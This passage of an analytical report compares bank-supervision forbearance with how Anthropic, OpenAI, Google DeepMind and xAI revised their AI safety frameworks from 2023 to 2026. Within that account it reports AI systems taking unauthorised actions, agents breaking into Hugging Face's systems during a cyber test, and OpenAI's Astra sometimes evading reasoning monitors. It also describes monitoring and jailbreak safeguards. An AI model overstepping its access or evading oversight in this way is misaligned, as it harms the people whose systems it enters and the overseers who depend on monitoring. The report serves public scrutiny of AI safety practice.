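| Loss in the bad scenario | 20 | 20 |
| Capital at the end | 60 | 45 |
| Capital ratio at the end | 6.0% | 4.5% |
| Result | Passes | Short by 10 |

The assessment took a year and involved about 6,000 people and 26 national supervisors, according to the ECB's *Assessment of 130 euro area banks in 2014*. The ECB published its methods in detail and reported separately how much of each bank's shortfall came from the asset review. It also challenged the banks' projections, according to the National Bank of Slovakia's *Results of the comprehensive assessment*.

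The review found that the 130 banks had overvalued their assets by €48 billion and should have classified another €136 billion of loans and other exposures as non-performing (ECB, 2014). Twenty-five banks were short of capital, by €25 billion in total. Nine of them were Italian (Mondaq, *ECB comprehensive assessment results announced*). Twelve of the 25 had already raised €15 billion during 2014, and the rest had up to nine months to close their gaps (RTTNews, *ECB Detects EUR 25 Bln Capital Shortfall At 25 European Banks*, 2014).

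Unlike national supervisors, the ECB had a one-time incentive to find losses at these banks. Any losses it found before taking over supervision in November 2014 would reflect on its predecessors, while any it missed would soon become its own problem. But the ECB was slow to get some weak banks repaired. Monte dei Paschi di Siena, one of the Italian banks that fell short in the review, raised capital afterward and still needed a government rescue in 2017.

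After the review, banks moved their loan valuations towards the ECB's preferences, even where their earlier choices had fully complied with the accounting rules. The effect was weaker where a strong local supervisor interfered.

### Local and distant supervisors

Distant supervisors might oversee worse banks, so a fair comparison needs two supervisors examining the same bank. This happens in the rotation that Correia and colleagues studied, where state and federal examiners alternate on a fixed cycle of 12 or 18 months. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012) used this rotation in *Inconsistent Regulators* to compare state and federal examiners' ratings. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, their data covered banks with less than $10 billion of assets from 1996 to 2010.

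Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners, who partly reversed this by raising ratings more often. The same banks reported more bad loans, lower profits and higher capital ratios under federal examiners. Federal and state examiners alternate on a fixed schedule, so differences between the banks can't explain these results.

States whose examiners were more lenient relative to federal ones also had more bank failures, and their banks were less likely to repay government aid. This evidence is weaker, since a state with a struggling economy might have both more failures and more lenient examiners.

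In their 2012 draft, Agarwal and colleagues attributed some of the leniency to the industry's influence over its regulators. In the published 2014 version, they found no support for self-interest as an explanation, including hopes of a later job at a bank. They pointed instead to state examiners' greater concern for the local economy and, to some extent, their smaller resources. These results suggest that local supervisors can be lenient even without ownership ties like those of American thrifts, which had owned the regional banks whose presidents supervised them.

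The transfer of large banks to ECB supervision allowed a similar comparison in Europe. These banks often lend to the same companies as smaller banks that stayed under national supervisors, and each bank's own risk models help determine how much capital it must hold against a loan. Haselmann, Singla and Vig (2022), in *Supranational Supervision*, found that banks under the ECB had to increase the capital they held against loans to the same company, relative to banks under national supervisors. National supervisors had been treating larger banks more favourably, and the ECB removed that advantage.

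More distant supervision also had drawbacks. Haselmann and colleagues found that banks' risk models became less informative under central supervision, perhaps because a common standard leaves less room for local knowledge. *Supranational supervision* also reports that some particularly risky business shifted as supervision of the larger banks tightened. Fiordelisi, Ricci and Lopes (2016) found that banks due to come under ECB supervision cut their lending more than other banks to raise their capital ratios.

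Cutting loans to borrowers with no realistic chance of repaying would be a benefit, and central supervision reduced credit mainly to companies with very high credit risk. It also increased credit to companies with no record of late payment. More and better staff at the centre seem to explain these changes better than a change in incentives does. If so, a well-staffed local supervisor might achieve much of the same result.

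### Whether disclosure needs public money

Sweden announced its guarantee before it valued the banks' loans, and the US Treasury offered capital before supervisors named the weak firms. The European bodies that ran the 2010 and 2011 stress tests had no money for rescues, and some of the governments backing the banks were in trouble themselves. These cases may suggest that disclosure works only when money is available to cover the losses.

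In Shapiro and Skeie's model, too, a regulator short of money keeps quiet about a weak bank. *Runs versus Lemons* (Faria-e-Castro, Martinez and Philippon, 2017) adds the harm that this silence does to sound banks. Suppose investors know that two of ten banks are each short by 10, but not which two. The eight sound banks then have to pay more for funding, because any of them might be one of the weak ones. A test that identified the weak banks would help the eight but could start runs on the other two. A government that can easily find 20 will publish the results, while one that can't may prefer a vague test that leaves all ten under suspicion. In the paper's model, a government with strong finances can even end up spending less by disclosing, because the sound banks can then fund themselves.

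On this account, officials look harder for bank losses when public money is available to cover them. That fits the 2010 and 2011 stress tests, since honest tests might have exposed losses that Ireland or Spain could not afford to cover. But a promise of public money would not have made those tests accurate while they relied on the banks' own loan values.

The 2014 review is the best evidence that outside checks don't always need public money to work. The ECB had no fund of its own for recapitalising banks, yet it found €25 billion of shortfalls, and the banks had raised more than half of that before publication. They had a year's warning, the worst of the euro crisis had passed, and the remaining shortfall was small enough for private investors or national governments to cover. Public money therefore seems necessary when a shortfall is too large for private investors to cover quickly, as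 it was at Nordbanken and Gota.

That makes an outside check hard to design, because nobody knows how large a bank's capital shortfall is until someone has looked. Central supervisors also have political reasons not to find a large one. National supervisors sit on the board that prepares the ECB's supervisory decisions, and the ECB needs governments to pay for any rescue that private investors refuse to fund. So although a distant authority is less exposed to a local bank's friends, it faces more pressure from the finance ministries that would have to pay.

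## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published a safety framework called the Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. By July 2026 it had issued nine versions, and its page updated on 2 December still listed the July version, 3.4, as current (Anthropic, 2026). The company can change the policy without outside consent, but it logs the changes, so outsiders can compare the date of each change with what Anthropic's models could do at the time.

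### Versions 1.0 to 2.2

The first version defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own required safeguards. If a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic was supposed to stop. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes this as a binary trigger, under which Anthropic would stop training an AI that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain the AI would be safe.

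Version 2.0, issued in October 2024, kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards but relaxed the testing schedule. The earlier policy required Anthropic to run a full set of tests whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for more efficient methods) had grown fourfold, or after three months of smaller improvements. Version 2.0 extended the three-month interval to six months. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the shorter interval had forced staff to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing.

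The company had also missed the three-month deadline by three days. Anthropic (2026) listed this as one of four lapses in a review of the policy's first year that is still on its website. It had also replaced the specified tests of autonomous ability without amending the policy. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. In one domain, the tests were not designed to meet the policy's requirement to show that a model would still be safe after a sixfold increase in scale.

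Anthropic said that the lapses posed minimal risk, which is plausible for the three-day delay. But it responded mostly by changing the rules it had failed to meet. Version 2.0 doubled the interval, dropped the sixfold margin and reworded the passage about the specified tests. This still looks more like revision than forbearance, because the company disclosed the lapses itself, its reasons concerned the quality of the tests, and it had not yet found that any model had reached a dangerous threshold.

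Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, is harder to judge. The ASL-3 security standard required Anthropic to be able to stop certain kinds of attackers from stealing a model. The requirement already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and version 2.2 also excluded all other state-compromised insiders and sophisticated insiders acting on their own. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3.

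Anthropic argued that the main danger was large numbers of people getting help with weapons from an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards) was more likely to cause this than theft by one of the few employees capable of it. This argument is about the merits of the rule and would have applied equally a year earlier. But the company removed part of the standard just before a model first had to meet it. If Anthropic could not have met the original standard by 22 May, the amendment let it avoid either a delay or an open breach.

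### The rewrite of February 2026

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Crossing it would have required the company to argue in writing that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic said that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risks even though it had concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold.

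Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the framework and dropped the promise to pause. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's recommendations for all developers and its own plans differ most for models that could dramatically speed up AI research. It recommends that any developer with such a model be able to argue strongly that even attackers backed by leading states could not steal and misuse it. Its own plan is to fund ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical AI development work, examine its models' behaviour systematically, and get better at finding jailbreaks. The company could complete all of these substantial projects and still fall short of the security it recommends.

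Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet. An executive told Time that there was no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reports. The second reason was that the old rules were too specific. Anthropic had found fixed lists of controls for future models "overly rigid", and it could not say in advance which tests would show whether a model had crossed a threshold.

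The first argument describes a real prisoner's dilemma, but it does not show that the old thresholds were in the wrong place. Anthropic also had rivals in 2023, when it made the promise. One of its board members wrote that the new system was more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase alludes to Ulysses, who has himself tied up because he knows he will later want to steer towards the Sirens. The rope is meant to take away his flexibility at that moment, and any rule meant to overcome time inconsistency has the same purpose.

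Critics object that a commitment is worth little if the company can rewrite it when it starts to matter. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI companies closely, expects them to change a threshold or find another way around it if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he also expects them to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed a threshold even if it is technically below it. He wants companies to honour thresholds even when a crossing seems not to count. That would sometimes delay a harmless model, but a company that decides case by case which crossings count is relying on its own judgement rather than a rule.

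Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy during a dispute with the US Defense Department over limits on military use of Claude. Those limits came from the company's terms of use, which the policy treats as separate. The policy attributes the change to the collective action problem, and the timing alone is weak evidence that the dispute contributed.

### What version 3.4 requires

Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a risk report covering its released models and the riskiest ones it uses internally. For each danger, the report must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and discuss whether the company has crossed a threshold and is meeting the matching industry-wide recommendation. It must also explain why the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who oversees the policy, normally approve the report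 and decide whether to proceed.

Anthropic must also publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls public goals rather than hard commitments. It met one goal, an automated system for finding jailbreaks, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

The policy still requires Anthropic to delay models in two situations, both of which depend on competitors. In the table, a "highly capable" model is one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research.

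| Situation | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|
| It has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and delay development and deployment as needed until it can or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it does |
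| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these duties requires a delay in a close race with one careless competitor, because Anthropic would not be clearly ahead and not all its competitors would be safe. The first two duties also apply only when the evidence about competitors is clear or strong, so uncertainty makes a delay less likely to be required. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but this leaves the decision to the company.

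A separate procedure covers the marginal risk argument, the claim that a model adds little risk because other developers' models already pose the same risk. Suppose five companies offer similar models, any one of which would give an attacker the same help, and together the models create a 4 percent chance of catastrophe. Withdrawing one model would leave the chance at about 4 percent, so each company can truthfully say that its model adds almost no risk. If all five keep offering their models for this reason, the chance of catastrophe stays at 4 percent.

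If Anthropic judges the industry's overall risk to be high and relies partly on this argument to go ahead, its risk report must compare its models and safeguards with competitors' and explain how the comparison affected the decision. The report must also describe the benefits of continuing and what the company has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the report. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls about how to interpret the policy, and would presumably decide whether the role is major.

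The trust is meant to be independent, with trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic. It can elect a majority of the company's directors, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Its approval therefore carries more weight than a decision by the chief executive alone. But the board need only consult the trust before changing the policy, including the approval requirement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can also overrule the trust.

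### The AI research threshold

The threshold for automated AI research is met if either of two conditions holds. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that AI progress runs at twice both the fastest sustained rate achieved without significant help from AI and the rate Anthropic would expect without such help. For the second condition, it must also be plausible that automation caused much of the increase, and continued progress at that pace must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. The policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed.

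In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of methods each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. If progress doubled in rate, two years of progress would happen in one, for an 81-fold gain.

Anthropic revised this definition twice within five months of introducing it. Version 3.1, in April, specified that the definition referred to the pace of progress, not researchers' productivity. Version 3.4, in July, ruled out cases in which progress is steady but would be much slower without AI. For example, Anthropic would not consider the threshold met if growth in computing power slowed and help from AI exactly made up for it. Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to detect self-reinforcing progress. This explanation concerns the rule's purpose, but the change also removed one way of crossing the threshold when the company was already close to it.

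The next risk report covered Anthropic's position as of 15 July, a week after version 3.4 took effect. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. One indicator in the private report implied 1.97. On the scale in the policy's example, that would be about a 76-fold yearly gain, compared with 81-fold at the threshold.

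Brinsa took these details from outside reviews by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates advanced AI models. An earlier METR review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

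METR also spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research, using internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers therefore have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust, but they can at least see that an outsider disagreed with the company's public wording.

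Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. In its prospectus, as amended on 2 November, it warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a second amendment on 10 November, it said it had determined that the threshold was met, according to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. A document published the day before said that Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the company based its determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

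Version 2.2 also barred Anthropic from training or deploying a model that reached a threshold for dramatically faster AI progress unless adequate safeguards were in place. Under version 3.4, the November finding does not by itself block training or deployment. A highly capable model requires outside review if the public risk report omits important information, and it can trigger the duties that depend on competitors. But those provisions apply to models, while the finding concerned the company's pace and models it had not yet built, so it is unclear which provisions now apply. Anthropic told investors it was still "evaluating the implications".

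### What Anthropic paused in November 2026

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay in training the company's next model. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that the delay applied to pretraining, the first stage of building a model. Some reports confused it with a separate pause in releasing new models. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes the six weeks as a delay in public release, but also quotes Amodei treating the release pause as a different decision.

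| What Anthropic held back | For how long | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | To strengthen security and make the model's behaviour match human intentions more closely |
| General release of new advanced models | Until its filters against misuse improve, with no stated date | The filters were not yet good enough for more capable models |
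| Full internal use of one advanced model | While it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring | To limit risk inside the company |

Anthropic also planned to try waiting 14 days before using an advanced model to help build the next one. Amodei is proposing legislation that would require a much longer wait.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls Anthropic's measures voluntary and unilateral. Neither Johnson nor Ortutay links the delays to a clause of the Responsible Scaling Policy. The clause for a company in the lead probably did not apply, since Amodei says that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also said that no particular incident had prompted the training delay. By contrast, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes an earlier pause, in which the company stopped training some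 unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions.

These pauses are evidence that a company in a close race can sometimes stop. Anthropic was under competitive pressure. In September, soon after Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown, it considered releasing a model to counter OpenAI's momentum, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). Yet its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the training delay. Investors may have thought that a six-week delay would cost little, or they may have been reacting to something else. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, mentions rumours that weekend of a code-breaking breakthrough at the company.

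Anthropic also made sacrifices that do not depend on the share price. It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. But it chose the length of the delay itself, and it will judge in January whether it has made enough progress to resume. The managers who make these decisions could end the next delay early without breaking any rule.

### Revision or forbearance

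People who are correcting honest mistakes should sometimes tighten a rule, and Anthropic has done so.

| Version | Looser | Tighter |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Less frequent tests; the ability to survive and copy itself no longer triggers stronger safeguards automatically | New threshold for AI research; reports on capabilities and safeguards |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No duty to define the next level's tests in advance | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes |
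| 2.2, May 2025 | More insiders excluded from the security standard | – |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No unilateral pause | Regular risk reports; public safety goals |
| 3.2, April 2026 | – | The trust can demand outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Narrower AI research threshold; fewer staff see the full risk report | Anthropic must disclose when it has redacted a public report |

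Most of the rules Anthropic has tightened since 2025 cover what it must disclose and who reviews it, while the changes that loosened the policy reduced what the company must do about a danger. The new reviews have had some effect, since METR publicly disputed the company's account of its own progress, but METR could not make Anthropic delay a model.

Dropping the promise to pause unilaterally looks more like forbearance than the correction of a mistake. Anthropic dropped it two weeks after admitting that it was struggling to show its models were below a threshold, and mainly because of what rivals might do. Vague thresholds were a problem, but Anthropic could have rewritten them and kept the promise to pause. In its favour, it announced the weaker rule before relying on it. Its risk reports must also discuss whether it meets the stricter standards it recommends to others, so readers can still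 see part of the gap between those standards and its practice.

The November finding is evidence to the contrary. Anthropic declared its threshold met based on a forecast, while its newest model still seemed to fall short, which a company determined to avoid the threshold would be unlikely to do. But the declaration had milder consequences for the company than it would have had a year earlier, because it no longer required a halt. Governments have similarly been more willing to reveal bank losses when they had the money to cover them.

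Anthropic also had a legal reason to be candid, because a company selling shares can be sued for leaving important facts out of its prospectus. Two days after the second amendment, Zinner found no separate announcement of the finding in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

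## Safety frameworks at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI

In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model appeared to reach the most dangerous level in the company's safety framework. OpenAI still had a written rule to halt development, although Anthropic had dropped its own promise to pause six months earlier. OpenAI slowed down, strengthened its safeguards and released the model within four weeks. Whether it followed the rule depends on the wording of the framework, which OpenAI had rewritten in April 2025.

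### High and Critical

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tests its models for abilities that could cause severe harm, which it defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The framework sets two thresholds in each of three areas.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training real help in creating a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the technical work without people |
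| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |
| AI research | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

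A model at the High level needs safeguards before release and tighter security during development. A model at the Critical level also needs safeguards against severe harm during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. OpenAI had not worked out what those safeguards should be, so if a model reached Critical, it was to "halt further development" until it had specified good enough standards.

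The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own leaders, judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. Top management can accept or reject its recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

### What the 2025 rewrite removed

The first version, from December 2023, also had Low and Medium levels. OpenAI dropped them, saying they had played no part in running the framework. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk" and would now consider releasing high-risk models if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger. The change was smaller than this suggests, because the old rule rated the risk that remained after safeguards, so a dangerous model with good enough protection could already qualify for release.

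OpenAI also stopped testing specifically for persuasion, where its recent models had already reached Medium, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Medium was the highest rating the old rule allowed at release, so a higher rating would have required OpenAI to add safeguards or hold a model back. The company argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the remedies had to come from society at large. It would instead rely on banning the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and on investigating misuse. This argument concerns the rule itself, but it would have applied equally in 2023, when OpenAI chose to include persuasion.

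Other changes made the framework stricter. OpenAI added safeguards against a model that causes harm on its own initiative, including when only staff use it, and began requiring a separate report on whether safeguards work. The outside critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says the attention to internal use is much better than before. It also objects that the sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

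One of the new requirements led to a dispute in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a watchdog group accused the company of breaking its own safety commitments. For models at the High level, the framework requires safeguards against a misbehaving model before large-scale use inside the company. OpenAI took this to cover only models that can also act alone for long periods. The framework mentions such autonomy in its description of the risk but not in its list of required safeguards. Either reading is therefore possible, and OpenAI, which wrote the framework, chose which one to apply.

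### The competitor clause

The 2025 framework also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires OpenAI to rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed, publicly acknowledge that it is adjusting its safeguards, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

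Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 95 of every 100 dangerous requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose filters stop 50. OpenAI could lower its own figure to 60 and still be more protective than the rival. It could also argue that the change adds little risk because attackers would use the rival's model anyway. A third company with the same clause could then weaken its filters too. The last condition keeps each careful company's safeguards stronger than the weakest developer's, but it may let them fall far below their original level.

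OpenAI's condition that its safeguards stay stricter than a rival's is still somewhat useful. In 2008 Europe's accounting rule-makers claimed to be matching an American option but produced one that was much looser in practice. A similar condition would have ruled that out. OpenAI also promises to share information showing that its safeguards remain stronger. But it makes all four judgements itself, and the judgement about overall risk is a form of the marginal risk argument.

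OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. When its Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models and the safeguards those companies use. None of the four conditions applies to this step, although OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for major releases.

OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause. Using it would require a public announcement, and when the company announced its first Critical model, it defended the release by citing the strength of its safeguards and did not mention a rival.

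### The first Critical model

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In response, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks while it secured its research systems. The incident did not involve Astra, a more capable model then in development. But on 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity.

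OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described a slowdown until the right safeguards were in place, "as required by the company's preparedness framework". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented the slowdown as keeping an old promise. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), he wrote that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outran safety.

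On 18 August, OpenAI reported that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) was on hold and that many Astra workloads were still paused. It restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, it confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

| Critical level in the 2025 framework | What OpenAI did with Astra |
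|---|---|
| Halt development until OpenAI has specified standards for safeguards and security | Paused work that fell short of new security requirements and continued some work that met them |
| Have safeguards during development that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm | Encrypted the model, isolated research systems, monitored all its use of tools, and tested its behaviour before wider internal use |
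| Have sufficient safeguards before release | Trained the model to resist misuse, limited access to its most advanced cyber abilities, and extended monitoring to customers' use |
| Update the framework before any model reaches Critical (an expectation, not a duty) | Announced a rewrite on 18 August, but rated and released Astra under the existing thresholds |

On a strict reading of its framework, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra on 7 August unless it had already specified a Critical standard. It was still defining and introducing its new security requirements that month, and it let some Astra work continue. On a looser reading, the halt applied only once OpenAI had concluded that the model was Critical, and the new requirements existed by 1 September. The framework partly supports the looser reading, because for models forecast to reach Critical it calls for extra safeguards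 during development and does not repeat the word "halt".

The looser reading makes the halt a weak rule, because OpenAI could end it by writing a standard and then judging that it had met that standard. American bank supervisors, by contrast, know before a bank gets into trouble that closure is due when its capital falls to 2 percent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that came with the model, only summarizes the internal report on safeguards. OpenAI withheld the rest partly because it could help attackers. That is a fair reason, but it leaves outsiders unable to fully check why the company thought four weeks of work was enough.

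The published evidence is mixed. On a set of prompts designed to defeat its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor. Four private firms looked for serious ways around the full set of safeguards and found none that met OpenAI's criteria. However, Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, and monitoring was one of the main safeguards OpenAI was relying on. When testers told Astra to evade the systems that read its reasoning, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI itself disclosed these monitoring problems, and added that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall.

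OpenAI also could have argued for a lower rating, based on tests by the security company Irregular. Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult challenges in those tests, up from 34 for the previous model, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts did see Astra break into well-protected software, and the company chose the stricter rating.

OpenAI was also fairly open about its biology tests. When it replaced two of the tests it used for the Critical level, it published Astra's results on the old tests too. The change could have hidden a model that was close to the limit, but Astra scored far below the old thresholds. On one test, it scored zero against a threshold of 30 percent. The thresholds on the new tests are provisional, and OpenAI expects to change them.

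### Stricter practice before stricter rules

OpenAI's monitoring practice became stricter in August 2026. Before the Hugging Face incident, the company had concentrated monitoring on the internal work it considered riskiest. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) extends monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing that involves tools, for any model at least as capable as Astra's predecessor. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needs of the monitored work.

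OpenAI adopted these measures during a close race, even though they slowed its work. But they came after an embarrassing security failure, so they are better evidence that companies learn from accidents than that a written threshold can make them stop. The incident led to the two-week training pause, and the threshold added further controls and delays.

OpenAI has not yet shown how much of this will become a lasting commitment. In May, OpenAI (2026) issued a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets new legal requirements, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was now rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. Changing a rule at that point is typical of forbearance,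 but the rewrite could also supply the missing Critical standard. A useful version would state what evidence would show a safeguard is inadequate, and keep some form of the halt for those cases.

Critical ratings soon became more common. In September, OpenAI had rated the cheaper GPT-6 Sol only High for cybersecurity. On 17 November, it released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol and rated both Critical, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra also reached High for AI research, a level at which the 2025 framework requires tighter security but no pause.

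### Comparing twelve companies

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and are grouped by how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and how it governs its decisions. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

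The standards of an industry with decades of accidents behind it are demanding for such new policies. But Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54 percent if it adopted the best commitment found at any of the twelve companies on every criterion. The gap between this combined best practice and the median company was widest in governance, where they scored 75 and 20 percent. Seven of the twelve companies received no credit for internal audit.

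The scores measure whether a company has written down a commitment, not whether it keeps it. A company with a vague framework may still act carefully, as OpenAI partly did with Astra. The study is more useful for showing how much freedom the companies have left themselves. Most use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and several measure risk relative to competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry.

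The study also found that some commitments had become weaker or less specific over time without clear justification. It cautions that outsiders cannot easily tell legitimate adaptation from weakening unless a company logs its changes and the reasons for them. OpenAI's 2025 framework includes such a log, so outsiders can at least challenge the company's explanation for dropping the lower levels.

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, has both loosened and tightened its framework. In the first version, from May 2024, the company aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further training. In February 2025 it replaced those figures with an intention to test regularly. This let it choose more sensible times for testing, but left outsiders without a deadline for judging whether a test was late. In September 2025 it added a threshold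 for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own framework. It also extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft framework in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months, but took six. The August version gave a numerical limit for dishonesty, which is rare in these documents. xAI would accept a model that lied in fewer than half the cases on a particular honesty test. A limit that loose is easy to check but unlikely to constrain anyone.

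### Late safety reports

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. Google said that the March release was experimental and that it would publish a report when the model became generally available. But members of the public were already using the model, and Google itself decided whether the release counted as experimental. Experimental releases can still be a sensible way to find faults.

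xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report. An adviser to the company said that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI published no results until 20 August, six weeks after the release. During those weeks, outsiders had no way to compare the model's test results with the limits in xAI's draft framework.

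## AI laws and government agreements under pressure, 2024 to 2026

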